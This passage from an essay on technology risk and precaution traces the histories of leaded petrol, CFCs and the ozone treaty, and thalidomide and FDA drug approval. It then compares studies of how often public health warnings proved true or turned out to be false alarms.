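Kehoe argued that the additive should stay on sale until somebody demonstrated harm to the public. That might have been reasonable if independent scientists had been looking for harm, but the firms that profited from the additive controlled nearly all the research that could have found it. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous.

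Historians call this kind of campaign manufactured doubt, meaning the use of research, publicity and pressure to make a danger look less certain than it is. The best-known example is from the tobacco industry, where a Brown & Williamson executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Cigarette companies had to argue against a large body of published evidence. The lead industry had an easier task for most of the period, because nobody had paid for comparable studies of lead.

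In 1955, the published evidence on leaded petrol was lopsided, which complicates the idea of calibrated alarm. Someone who had read all of it would have found little reason to worry, and their calm would have matched the evidence. But a careful reader could have known the evidence was lopsided by looking at who had funded it.

The committee's own warnings and Kehoe's letters support the main points of this history. That support matters because Herbert Needleman, who helped write it, was himself a target of the industry and may have been one-sided. His story about DuPont's reasoning is less well supported. He says a DuPont chemist admitted, after a good deal of wine, that the company would not spend $100 million developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off.

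### Patterson and Needleman find the harm

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, and he wanted to know where it came from. In a 1965 paper, he argued that the amount of lead in modern people was typical but not natural. Using Greenland ice and ancient bodies, his group later estimated that amount at about 600 times the preindustrial level.

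Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could refute it. Patterson then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe testified that lead was an inevitable part of life on Earth. A week later, Patterson told the senators that natural processes moved about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year, while people released millions.

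Patterson had shown that people's ordinary exposure to lead was abnormally high, but not that it harmed them. Needleman, then a paediatrician in Boston, supplied much of the evidence of harm in 1979. A blood test mainly shows recent exposure, whereas teeth store lead for years, so Needleman and colleagues asked first- and second-grade pupils in Chelsea and Somerville, two towns near Boston, for their milk teeth as they fell out. More than 2,300 children handed one in.

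The researchers gave psychological tests to 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low ones. The testers did not know which group each child was in. The high-lead children scored about 4.5 IQ points lower, after allowing for differences such as the mother's intelligence and the parents' education. Teachers, who also did not know the lead levels, had rated 2,146 pupils. The more lead a child's tooth contained, the more likely the teacher was to call the child distractible or disorganised.

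A small shift in an average has large effects at the extremes, though the industry dismissed the difference as small. IQ tests are designed to have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. If every child lost five points, the share scoring below 70 would rise from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 would fall from 2.3% to 1.0%. In a country with four million births a year, about 100,000 more children born each year would score below 70.

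The study had weaknesses. Children in poor housing are exposed to more lead and have other disadvantages, and no statistical adjustment fully removes the effects of those disadvantages. An EPA panel criticised the analysis in 1983, and Needleman reanalysed the data and got much the same result. In 1991 two psychologists who had worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. A university hearing cleared him the next year.

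Later research contradicted Kehoe's theory that lead was safe below a threshold. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy. Children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about 3.9 IQ points lower than those with 2.4, and those with 20 scored only another 1.9 points lower. Each additional microgram therefore did more damage at low levels than at high ones.

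### How lead came out of petrol

The first federal rule came six years before Needleman's study, so the study can't have caused it. A major reason for the rule was that lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and General Motors, which had sold Ethyl in 1962, decided to meet the standard with converters.

EPA medical staff worried that somebody would invent a catalytic converter that tolerated lead, so they pushed for a separate rule on health grounds. The agency issued it in 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that nobody had been poisoned by lead in the air, and won at first. In 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, holding that a precautionary law allowed regulators to act before harm occurred. Industry had also exploited the 1973 oil crisis with a full-page newspaper advertisement claiming that unleaded petrol would waste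 a million barrels of oil a day. The EPA estimated 30,000.

Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Among children aged one to five, the average dropped from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to under 1 by the mid-2010s. Food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead solder, so the reduction in leaded petrol does not account for all of the fall.

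According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, Japan was the first country to regulate against leaded petrol, and Britain lagged behind Japan and the United States. In 1972 The Spectator reported on a long campaign against leaded petrol by the British chemist Derek Bryce-Smith, who argued that lead might affect the brain at levels too low to cause obvious poisoning. A better organised group, the Campaign for Lead-free Air, began in 1982. The next year a royal commission recommended unleaded petrol, and the government accepted almost at once.

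The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, although many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Needleman (1998) wrote in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that it took two years to put lead into American petrol and sixty to take it out.

In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The loss was nearly six points per person among those born in the late 1960s. Some of that lead came from paint and pipes. The United Nations Environment Programme says that ending leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure is much rougher, because it was scaled up from a few countries to the whole world. Even if the figure is several times too high, leaded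 petrol did far more damage than all the accidents at nuclear power stations.

### Why so few people were alarmed

People were frightened of tetraethyl lead in 1924, when it killed identifiable men in a bizarre way. They lost interest once the deaths stopped and sales resumed, although the danger to the public was only beginning.

Lead was familiar from paint, pipes and toys, and *Ethyl lead gas history* describes lead poisoning as one of the most frequently observed occupational diseases. Leaded petrol scored low on the traits that make people dread a hazard, since no single exhaust pipe could cause a disaster, and its benefits were obvious to anyone who drove.

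Nobody could identify individual victims either. A child who would have scored 104 on an IQ test might score 100, and neither the parents nor a doctor could tell that the child had been harmed. Every child had been exposed, so parents had no healthy children nearby to compare theirs with. Most people could not learn of the harm until somebody measured it across a large group.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* warns against mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm", and Hayhurst's argument about the 27 months is a good example. Leaded petrol is what researchers call a false negative, a real danger left unregulated despite early warnings. (Most of the cases in the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) are of this type, though it also looks at about 80 alleged false alarms.)

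### A warning about spray cans

Unlike lead, CFCs seemed safe. They did not burn or poison anyone, and they replaced refrigerants whose leaks had killed people. By the early 1970s manufacturers were also using them as propellants in deodorant and hairspray.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked in *Nature* where all this gas went. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, and the chlorine attacks the ozone that shields the Earth from that light:

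Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

Before 1974 nobody had considered that CFCs might damage the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency suggests there were some warning signs from the start, because the chemicals were artificial, long-lasting and bound to spread everywhere. Those signs are easier to see in hindsight. In 1930 stability was the main reason to think CFCs safe, and a rule against all stable new chemicals would have kept people using refrigerators that leaked poisonous gas.

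The public reacted quickly in 1974, although nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which would later overstate the danger of Alar, petitioned for a ban on CFC aerosols that November. Many shoppers switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. In June 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Sales of CFC sprays had fallen steeply by 1978, when federal agencies banned nearly all of them.

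The boycott worked because spray cans were easy to give up. Other uses of CFCs were harder to replace and changed little. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but it disputed the evidence and lobbied against further rules. The US National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from CFCs, from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% by 1984. An observer could fairly have concluded that the scare was ending.

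### The ozone hole and the treaty

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. They had found the hole by chance, in measurements taken there since 1957. An American satellite had also recorded it, but its software had flagged the readings as suspect. No model had predicted the loss, because the models left out chemical reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

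Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing over whether CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Aircraft flying into the hole took the decisive measurements that same month. The treaty required countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by the late 1990s, and it gave developing countries ten more years.

Those terms turned out to be too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. But the treaty required governments to review the controls at least every four years, and let them tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds majority without sending the change back to national parliaments. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996 for rich countries. The treaty also barred members from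 trading CFCs with countries outside it, so staying out gave a producer little advantage.

Two differences from leaded petrol probably mattered more to this success than the small number of producers and the availability of substitutes, which are the usual explanation. Those conditions helped, but a handful of firms also supplied leaded petrol, and engineers knew of alternatives to it in 1921. With CFCs, independent scientists could measure the chemicals and ozone without the industry's permission, and DuPont could expect to sell the replacements. Ethyl depended on one main product and had no similar alternative. DuPont had little reason to finish developing the replacements while CFCs were cheap and legal, but by 1986 it supported international limits, which would also bind its European competitors. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses far beyond Antarctica,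 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Activists contributed much more to the aerosol ban than to the treaty. The scientists' measurements and DuPont's change of position mattered more for later controls. Campaigners against leaded petrol in America had much less material to use, and the decisive pressure came from a car company that needed lead removed from petrol.

### Whether the rules went too far

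The benefits of the rules on lead far outweighed the costs, and if anything the rules came decades too late. In 1985 EPA economists estimated that removing about 90% of the lead still in petrol would cost roughly $600 million in 1986. They put the benefits at about $1.9 billion, mainly from lower spending on vehicle repairs and on children's medical care and schooling, or nearly $8 billion if the effect on adults' blood pressure was included.

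The case for the ozone treaty is even stronger. In a 2007 article, Sunstein cited an EPA estimate that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Such long forecasts are unreliable, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold.

The American ban on CFC inhalers for asthma, which took effect at the end of 2008, is harder to defend than the rest of the phase-out. The inhalers contained a trivial share of the world's CFCs, and patients had to buy newer patented ones instead. A 2015 study by Anupam Jena and colleagues found that the average amount insured patients paid per prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 in 2008. Patients' use of inhalers fell only slightly.

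Other errors were in the opposite direction. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that this will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. Production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

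The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that governments had assumed only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Actual emissions have been much higher and could delay recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions by seven years, according to Refindustry's report on the study, *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* (2026).

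The ozone layer is nevertheless recovering. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty. The 2022 international assessment, sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report.

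The Antarctic ozone hole in 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that helps measure it, blamed the weather and said that recovery was still on track. If the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000, the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger.

Monitoring also protects the treaty from cheats. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China cracked down. But large parts of the world, especially in the global South, still have too few monitoring stations. The treaty's members met in November 2026 but could not agree on the terms for countries hosting stations.

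## Thalidomide and the approval of new drugs

Alarm over the thalidomide disaster led the United States to close dangerous gaps in its drug rules, but the stricter system that followed probably kept some good medicines from patients for years. Some people now propose requiring similar approval before AI models are released.

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, and doctors gave free samples to women with morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of affected children at about 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, in addition to many deaths before birth.

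### Frances Kelsey's objections

Since 1938, American law had required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide. Supervisors at the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before, because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review.

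Kelsey recalled in an FDA oral history that many of the doctors' reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies. Each time she and her colleagues declared the application incomplete, Merrell had to resubmit it. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linking the drug to painful nerve damage in the arms and feet. She reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could do that to an adult, it might harm a fetus exposed for longer. She asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, but Merrell had only a study of its use in the final stage. The company kept pressing her to approve the drug, partly because sedatives sold best at Christmas. News of the birth defects arrived from Germany in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

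Kelsey had delayed the drug but never finally rejected it. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, sees no reason why the FDA would not have approved it eventually. Her own account gives this some support, since Merrell was willing to print a warning that nobody knew whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and the agency had accepted such warnings before. Still, the delay would have been a good decision even if thalidomide had turned out to be harmless, because she had a specific reason for suspicion and patients lost very little by waiting for one more sleeping pill.

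Thalidomide still harmed some people in the United States. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and had told some of them not to bother much with records. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that nearly 20,000 American patients received it and that the agency found 17 cases of birth defects in the country. At least seven of these cases involved pills from overseas.

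### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices. *Orphans in the Market* explains that his bill lacked support until thalidomide, and that Congress then dropped most of the measures to increase price competition. The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page in July 1962, and the Kefauver-Harris amendments became law in October. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose work the magazine Asterisk discusses, rejects the idea that catastrophe alone produces American drug law. Kefauver's hearings support his view, since pharmacologists had already used them to complain that companies tested their drugs badly.

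The amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies. Companies also had to submit their plans before testing a drug on people and, in most cases, get the subjects' consent. A drug could no longer reach the market merely because the FDA had missed a deadline.

*Deadly Overcaution*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another think tank that campaigns against regulation, calls the new effectiveness requirement ironic, because thalidomide was a failure of safety and the old law had kept it off the market. But 20,000 patients still received the drug under the old law, and the new rules on human testing addressed that directly. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) calls the amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that entrenched animal testing, although thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats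 and mice. The lack of birth defects in those animals is a good argument against relying on rodents, but a weaker one against controlled trials in people.

The demand for proof of effectiveness turned out to be well justified in its own right. Starting in 1966, thirty panels of experts reviewed about 3,400 products that the FDA had approved on safety alone. They found only 12% effective for everything their makers claimed. After years of further studies and lawsuits, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work.

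### The drug lag

The new law also gave officials more power to delay drugs. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect hearings and photographs of the victims. Delaying a good drug is much safer for the official. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) gives the example of a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year. Delaying it by a year would lead to about 1,000 deaths, but nobody could identify which patients died because of the delay.

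In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held many hearings on drugs the agency had approved and none on its failure to approve a drug. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, argues in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology) that regulators avoid approving potentially harmful products, whatever the consequences.

By the late 1960s the FDA took an average of 27 months to approve a new compound, up from seven in 1962. Critics called the resulting shortage and delay of new medicines the "drug lag". *FDA Drug Approval*, a 1980 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that foreign countries had approved some important drugs sooner.

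The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the damage from the 1962 amendments in 1973. He worked out how the number of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962, measuring demand by figures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used that relationship to project the number of new drugs in later years. The actual number fell far short of the projection, and he blamed the amendments for the whole gap. By Gieringer's account, Peltzman put the cost to consumers at $350–450 million a year and the benefits at $100 million.

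The number of new drugs did fall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, counted 233 new compounds from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966, and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

One reply was that the country had lost mostly useless drugs. Peltzman had checked this against three sets of expert ratings, which implied that under 10% of new compounds were ineffective, both before and after 1962. That is hard to reconcile with the FDA's figure of a third, but the FDA had also reviewed products other than new compounds, and those may have been ineffective more often.

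A stronger objection to Peltzman's estimate was that the amendments may not have caused the whole decline in new drugs. The decline had begun some months before they took effect, and it happened in other countries too. Researchers may have already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that the number of adventurous new drugs would have dropped even if the entire FDA staff had "gone fishing".

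Grabowski and his co-workers tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties, and thalidomide had injured British children, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. This is how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced for every $100 million it spent on research, after adjusting for inflation:

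| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23 | 41 |
| 1962–66 | 5 | 23 |
| 1966–70 | 4 | 14 |
| 1970–74 | 3 | 6 |

By the late 1960s the American figure had fallen to about a sixth of its starting level and the British one to about a third. From this they estimated that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of each new American drug and accounted for more than a third of the total increase. After Britain tightened its own rules, its figure fell faster than America's. The comparison has only two years of British data from before 1962, but it is much better evidence than a projection for one country.

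Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law reduced the supply of new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline. This affects his verdict, because if the law caused only a third of the loss and the cost shrinks in proportion, the cost is about $117–150 million a year, not much more than the benefits.

Some of the delay also protected Americans, because side effects appeared first in patients in countries with quicker approval. In 1982 the FDA approved an arthritis drug, Oraflex, through a new fast track, and the manufacturer soon withdrew it. Gieringer, a critic of the agency, counts 61 British and 11 American victims.

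### AIDS and faster approval

The AIDS epidemic made the people harmed by slow drug approval visible. In the mid-1980s patients often lived little more than a year after diagnosis, and there was no approved treatment. In 1986, a trial of the drug AZT ended early after 19 patients taking a placebo had died, compared with one taking AZT. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, within months of the application. That same month, activists in New York founded the protest group ACT UP.

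In October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay on the ground holding cardboard tombstones that blamed the agency for their deaths, and police arrested about 180 people. Activists had studied the regulations and trial design, and they made specific demands, such as an end to placebo trials for dying patients and access to drugs for people who could not join a trial.

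A 1987 rule had already given desperately ill patients wider access to experimental drugs, and the agency went further after the protests. In 1989 it let patients take the AIDS drug didanosine outside the trials still testing it. In 1992 it created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that probably predicts a benefit to patients. For AIDS this was usually a count of immune cells. The company must then run further studies to confirm that patients benefit.

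In 1992 Congress addressed the backlog by letting the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for meeting targets for review speed. According to Oncology News International's *FDA Improves Drug Approval Times*, the average approval took 33 months in 1987, 19 in 1992 and 13.5 by 1995 for drugs in the fee programme. Approval times were already falling before the fees, so the fees probably explain only part of the improvement. Much of the delay had come from a shortage of staff, so the agency could reduce it while still requiring proof.

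Faster review also had drawbacks. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study of the deadlines, which by then were ten months for a standard application and six for an urgent one. Carpenter and two colleagues at Harvard examined drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data.

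Surrogate endpoints can also mislead. In 1993 a large European trial found that giving AZT to people before they had symptoms raised their immune cell counts but did not help them live longer. Some AIDS activists then changed their minds about fast approval, and in 1994 the Treatment Action Group infuriated other activists by asking the FDA not to approve the next important drug, saquinavir, without a much larger trial. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995, about three months after the application, and drugs of its type, taken in combination, soon cut AIDS deaths sharply.

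All thirty HIV treatments that received accelerated approval up to mid-2021 met the requirement for follow-up studies. Cancer drugs have a weaker record, and many have shown little or no gain in survival.

Delaying a drug's approval can also be risky. In the 1980s AIDS patients formed buyers' clubs to import unapproved drugs, some of them useless. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) argues that any accounting of the FDA's costs should include the unsafe treatments people use before a better one is approved. It also finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

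### How much evidence each disease needs

AIDS patients asked regulators to accept weaker evidence because their disease was so deadly. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) turned that idea into a calculation in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* Even a useless drug sometimes does well in a trial by luck, and regulators usually limit the chance of this to 2.5%, whatever the disease. The paper's model sets a separate limit for each disease.

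The method measures each kind of mistake by its harm to health. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, a harm of c₁ per patient. Rejecting a drug that works leaves them with the disease, a harm of c₂. Both range from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). In the working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) take both values from American data for 2010, with c₁ equal to 0.07 for every drug. They assume that a drug has an even chance of working before the trial, and add the harm of giving a useless drug to trial participants and of making everyone else wait. They then compute the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

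Once the trial is over, the best pass mark amounts to a version of the decision rule in the first section. If P is the chance that the drug works, given the results, the regulator should approve it when:

P × c₂ > (1 − P) × c₁

For pancreatic cancer c₂ is 0.71, so a drug should be approved if it has more than a 9% chance of working (0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71)). For prostate cancer, which most patients survive, c₂ is only 0.05, so a drug needs more than a 58% chance.

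| Disease | Cost of rejecting a drug that works (c₂) | Best limit on false approvals | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives thresholds of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. In the working paper, the usual 2.5% is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. A regulator that applies the same rule to every drug can therefore be too cautious about some and not cautious enough about others. The threshold for HIV is close to 2.5% only because good treatments existed by 2010. With 1980s death rates, the model's result would have supported the activists' case.

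The finding that the FDA is too lax depends on trials being larger than conventional ones. A conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works would have 1,345 patients in each group. At that size, the model's best limit for prostate cancer is about 4%, which is looser than the usual rule. The main criticism is therefore that regulators accept trials that are too small for common, milder diseases.

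The figure for pancreatic cancer is probably too high. The model counts the entire burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, but most cancer drugs remove only part of that burden. If a drug removed a tenth of it, c₂ would be 0.071, and the drug would need about a 50% chance of working instead of 9%. The model also leaves out money. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *FDA clears drug for pancreatic cancer* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib, a pill priced at $39,800 a month. At such prices, approving useless drugs would be expensive as well as harmful to patients' health.

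Daraxonrasib didn't need a looser standard. In a trial of 500 patients, those who took it lived for a median of 13.2 months, compared with 6.7 on chemotherapy, and an effect that large is easy to detect. A higher limit on false approvals would matter mainly for drugs with modest effects, which are the hardest to distinguish from luck. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA's draft guidance now lets companies use some trial designs without a fixed limit, if the agency agrees in advance and they can justify the design in other ways.

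## What separates lasting overrestriction from overdue correction

The technologies described so far are famous, usually because something went badly wrong or unusually well, so they can't show how often alarm about a new technology turns out to be justified. Two studies estimated this from longer lists of warnings and reached very different answers.

### Thirty-one American warnings

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the engineer and sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 health warnings that Americans had heard between 1948 and 1971. He took them from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of case studies of public controversies over technology. They ranged from thalidomide and asbestos to fluoridated water and birth control pills. With at least 30 years of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of them valid and 13 mistaken. He then looked for differences between the valid and mistaken warnings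 that people could have noticed at the time, such as who raised the alarm, what biases its supporters had and how the media covered it.

The clearest sign of a valid warning was its source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizens' groups. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared on its own than if the news was already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had made unusual efforts to publicise were no more or less likely to be valid.

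With only 31 cases, a few changed verdicts could matter a great deal. Suppose scientists issued 15 of the warnings, 12 of them valid, and other people issued 16, 6 of them valid. The shares that were valid would be 80% and 38%, which fits Mazur's description. If two of the scientists' valid warnings later proved mistaken, and two of the other group's mistaken ones proved valid, the shares would be 67% and 50%, and a warning's source would be a much weaker guide to its validity.

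Mazur's signs work fairly well on later alarms. The chemists who warned about CFCs in 1974 were reporting their own research, and they were right. An advocacy group exaggerated the danger of Alar. GM soybeans reached Europe during the scare over mad cow disease. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA is harder to classify, because eminent scientists published it in a leading journal, yet the feared epidemic never came. But they were guessing about experiments nobody had done.

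Rachel Carson's warning about DDT would have failed both tests. According to a review in the magazine *Resources*, Carson wrote as a journalist, and her readers remembered a recent false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and the true one about thalidomide.

The finding about hype matters most for judging public alarm. Heavy coverage is one of the main causes of growing alarm, so the level of alarm may be weak evidence about the danger in either direction. But every warning in Mazur's sample had already become a public controversy, so the study compared high levels of alarm with even higher ones. A private warning like Mansfield Clark's 1922 letter about leaded petrol would not appear in such a sample. A reviewer in *Choice* observed that nobody had done a comparable study of warnings that people ignored and that later proved true.

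### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons*, in 2001, covered only dangers that governments had neglected. Its editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner updated that work in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, for the agency's 2013 volume.

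They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They accepted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a government had made a rule against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
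| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Alarm that led to no rule | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Of the four, only food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects, much resembles nuclear power or GM crops. The FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and allowed no new uses until the 1980s. Two of the others were responses to diseases. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, ruined the harvest again, and in 1976 the government vaccinated people against swine flu. The fourth was the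 warning label that the United States required in 1977 on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people.

The swine flu programme did the most harm. By mid-December 1976, health officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among everyone else. The programme cost the federal government over $100 million, and lawsuits probably cost about as much again.

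A false positive in this sense was not necessarily a mistake. Hansen and Tickner say that vaccinating everyone was not obviously wrong given what scientists knew in 1976, and that nobody could have known in 1977 that the rat results were misleading.

The main weakness of the count is that it leaves out rules that were serious mistakes but not false positives. Hansen and Tickner begin by saying that critics fear both rules against non-existent risks and excessive rules against minor ones, but their definition of a false positive covers only the first kind. German reactors could have had an accident, so closing them could never count as a false positive, however many people died from breathing coal smoke instead. Delaying a good drug could not count either if the drug had any of the side effects that worried the regulator.

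Their verdict on nuclear power shows how cases that don't fit their argument can be placed in the other categories. They correctly note that the United States never formally banned new plants. They also argue that critics consider accidents and radiation leaks but ignore radioactive waste and the high cost of reactors. But high cost gives a government little reason to forbid a reactor, though it is a reason for a utility not to build one.

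Requiring high confidence also lowers the number of false positives. If scientists are 60% sure that something is harmless, the case counts as unsettled. If they were 33% to 67% confident that each of the 32 unsettled cases was harmless, we would expect 11 to 21 of them to be harmless. Not all of those would be false positives, because some of the alarms, such as one about night lights and leukaemia, probably never led to a rule.

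Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, instead disputed the verdict of "real risk". He said the researchers had sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts and statistical associations as causes. They had called the danger from dioxin real partly by assuming that children swallowed contaminated soil. Cox argued that such criteria can make even a non-existent risk look real, which might explain why the search found so few false positives.

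### Why the two counts disagree

Mazur judged 42% of the warnings mistaken, while Hansen and Tickner counted fewer than 5% of their cases as false alarms. Their share might be expected to be higher than Mazur's, since critics of regulation supplied their longer list. Different definitions account for much of the gap. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur for seven of their 88 cases but count none of the seven as false alarms. They call two real risks (mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate), say that two never led to rules, and put the other three in three different categories. The *Resources* review calls the cranberry scare false, but Hansen and Tickner list it as unsettled.

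The samples also measure different things. Mazur's cases show how often well-publicised American health warnings proved true in the decades before 1971. Critics of regulation chose the cases in the longer list, and some of these critics had dismissed even ozone depletion and global warming, so the 28 real risks mainly show that those critics were often wrong. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", but they would need a fair sample of precautionary rules to support that. The false negatives they have in mind come from case studies that the European Environment Agency picked for their lessons. According to the agency's *More or less precaution?*, only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

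Mistaken warnings seem to be common, and governments seem to ignore many of them. Neither study shows how often the rules that follow such warnings do more harm than good.

### Six technologies compared

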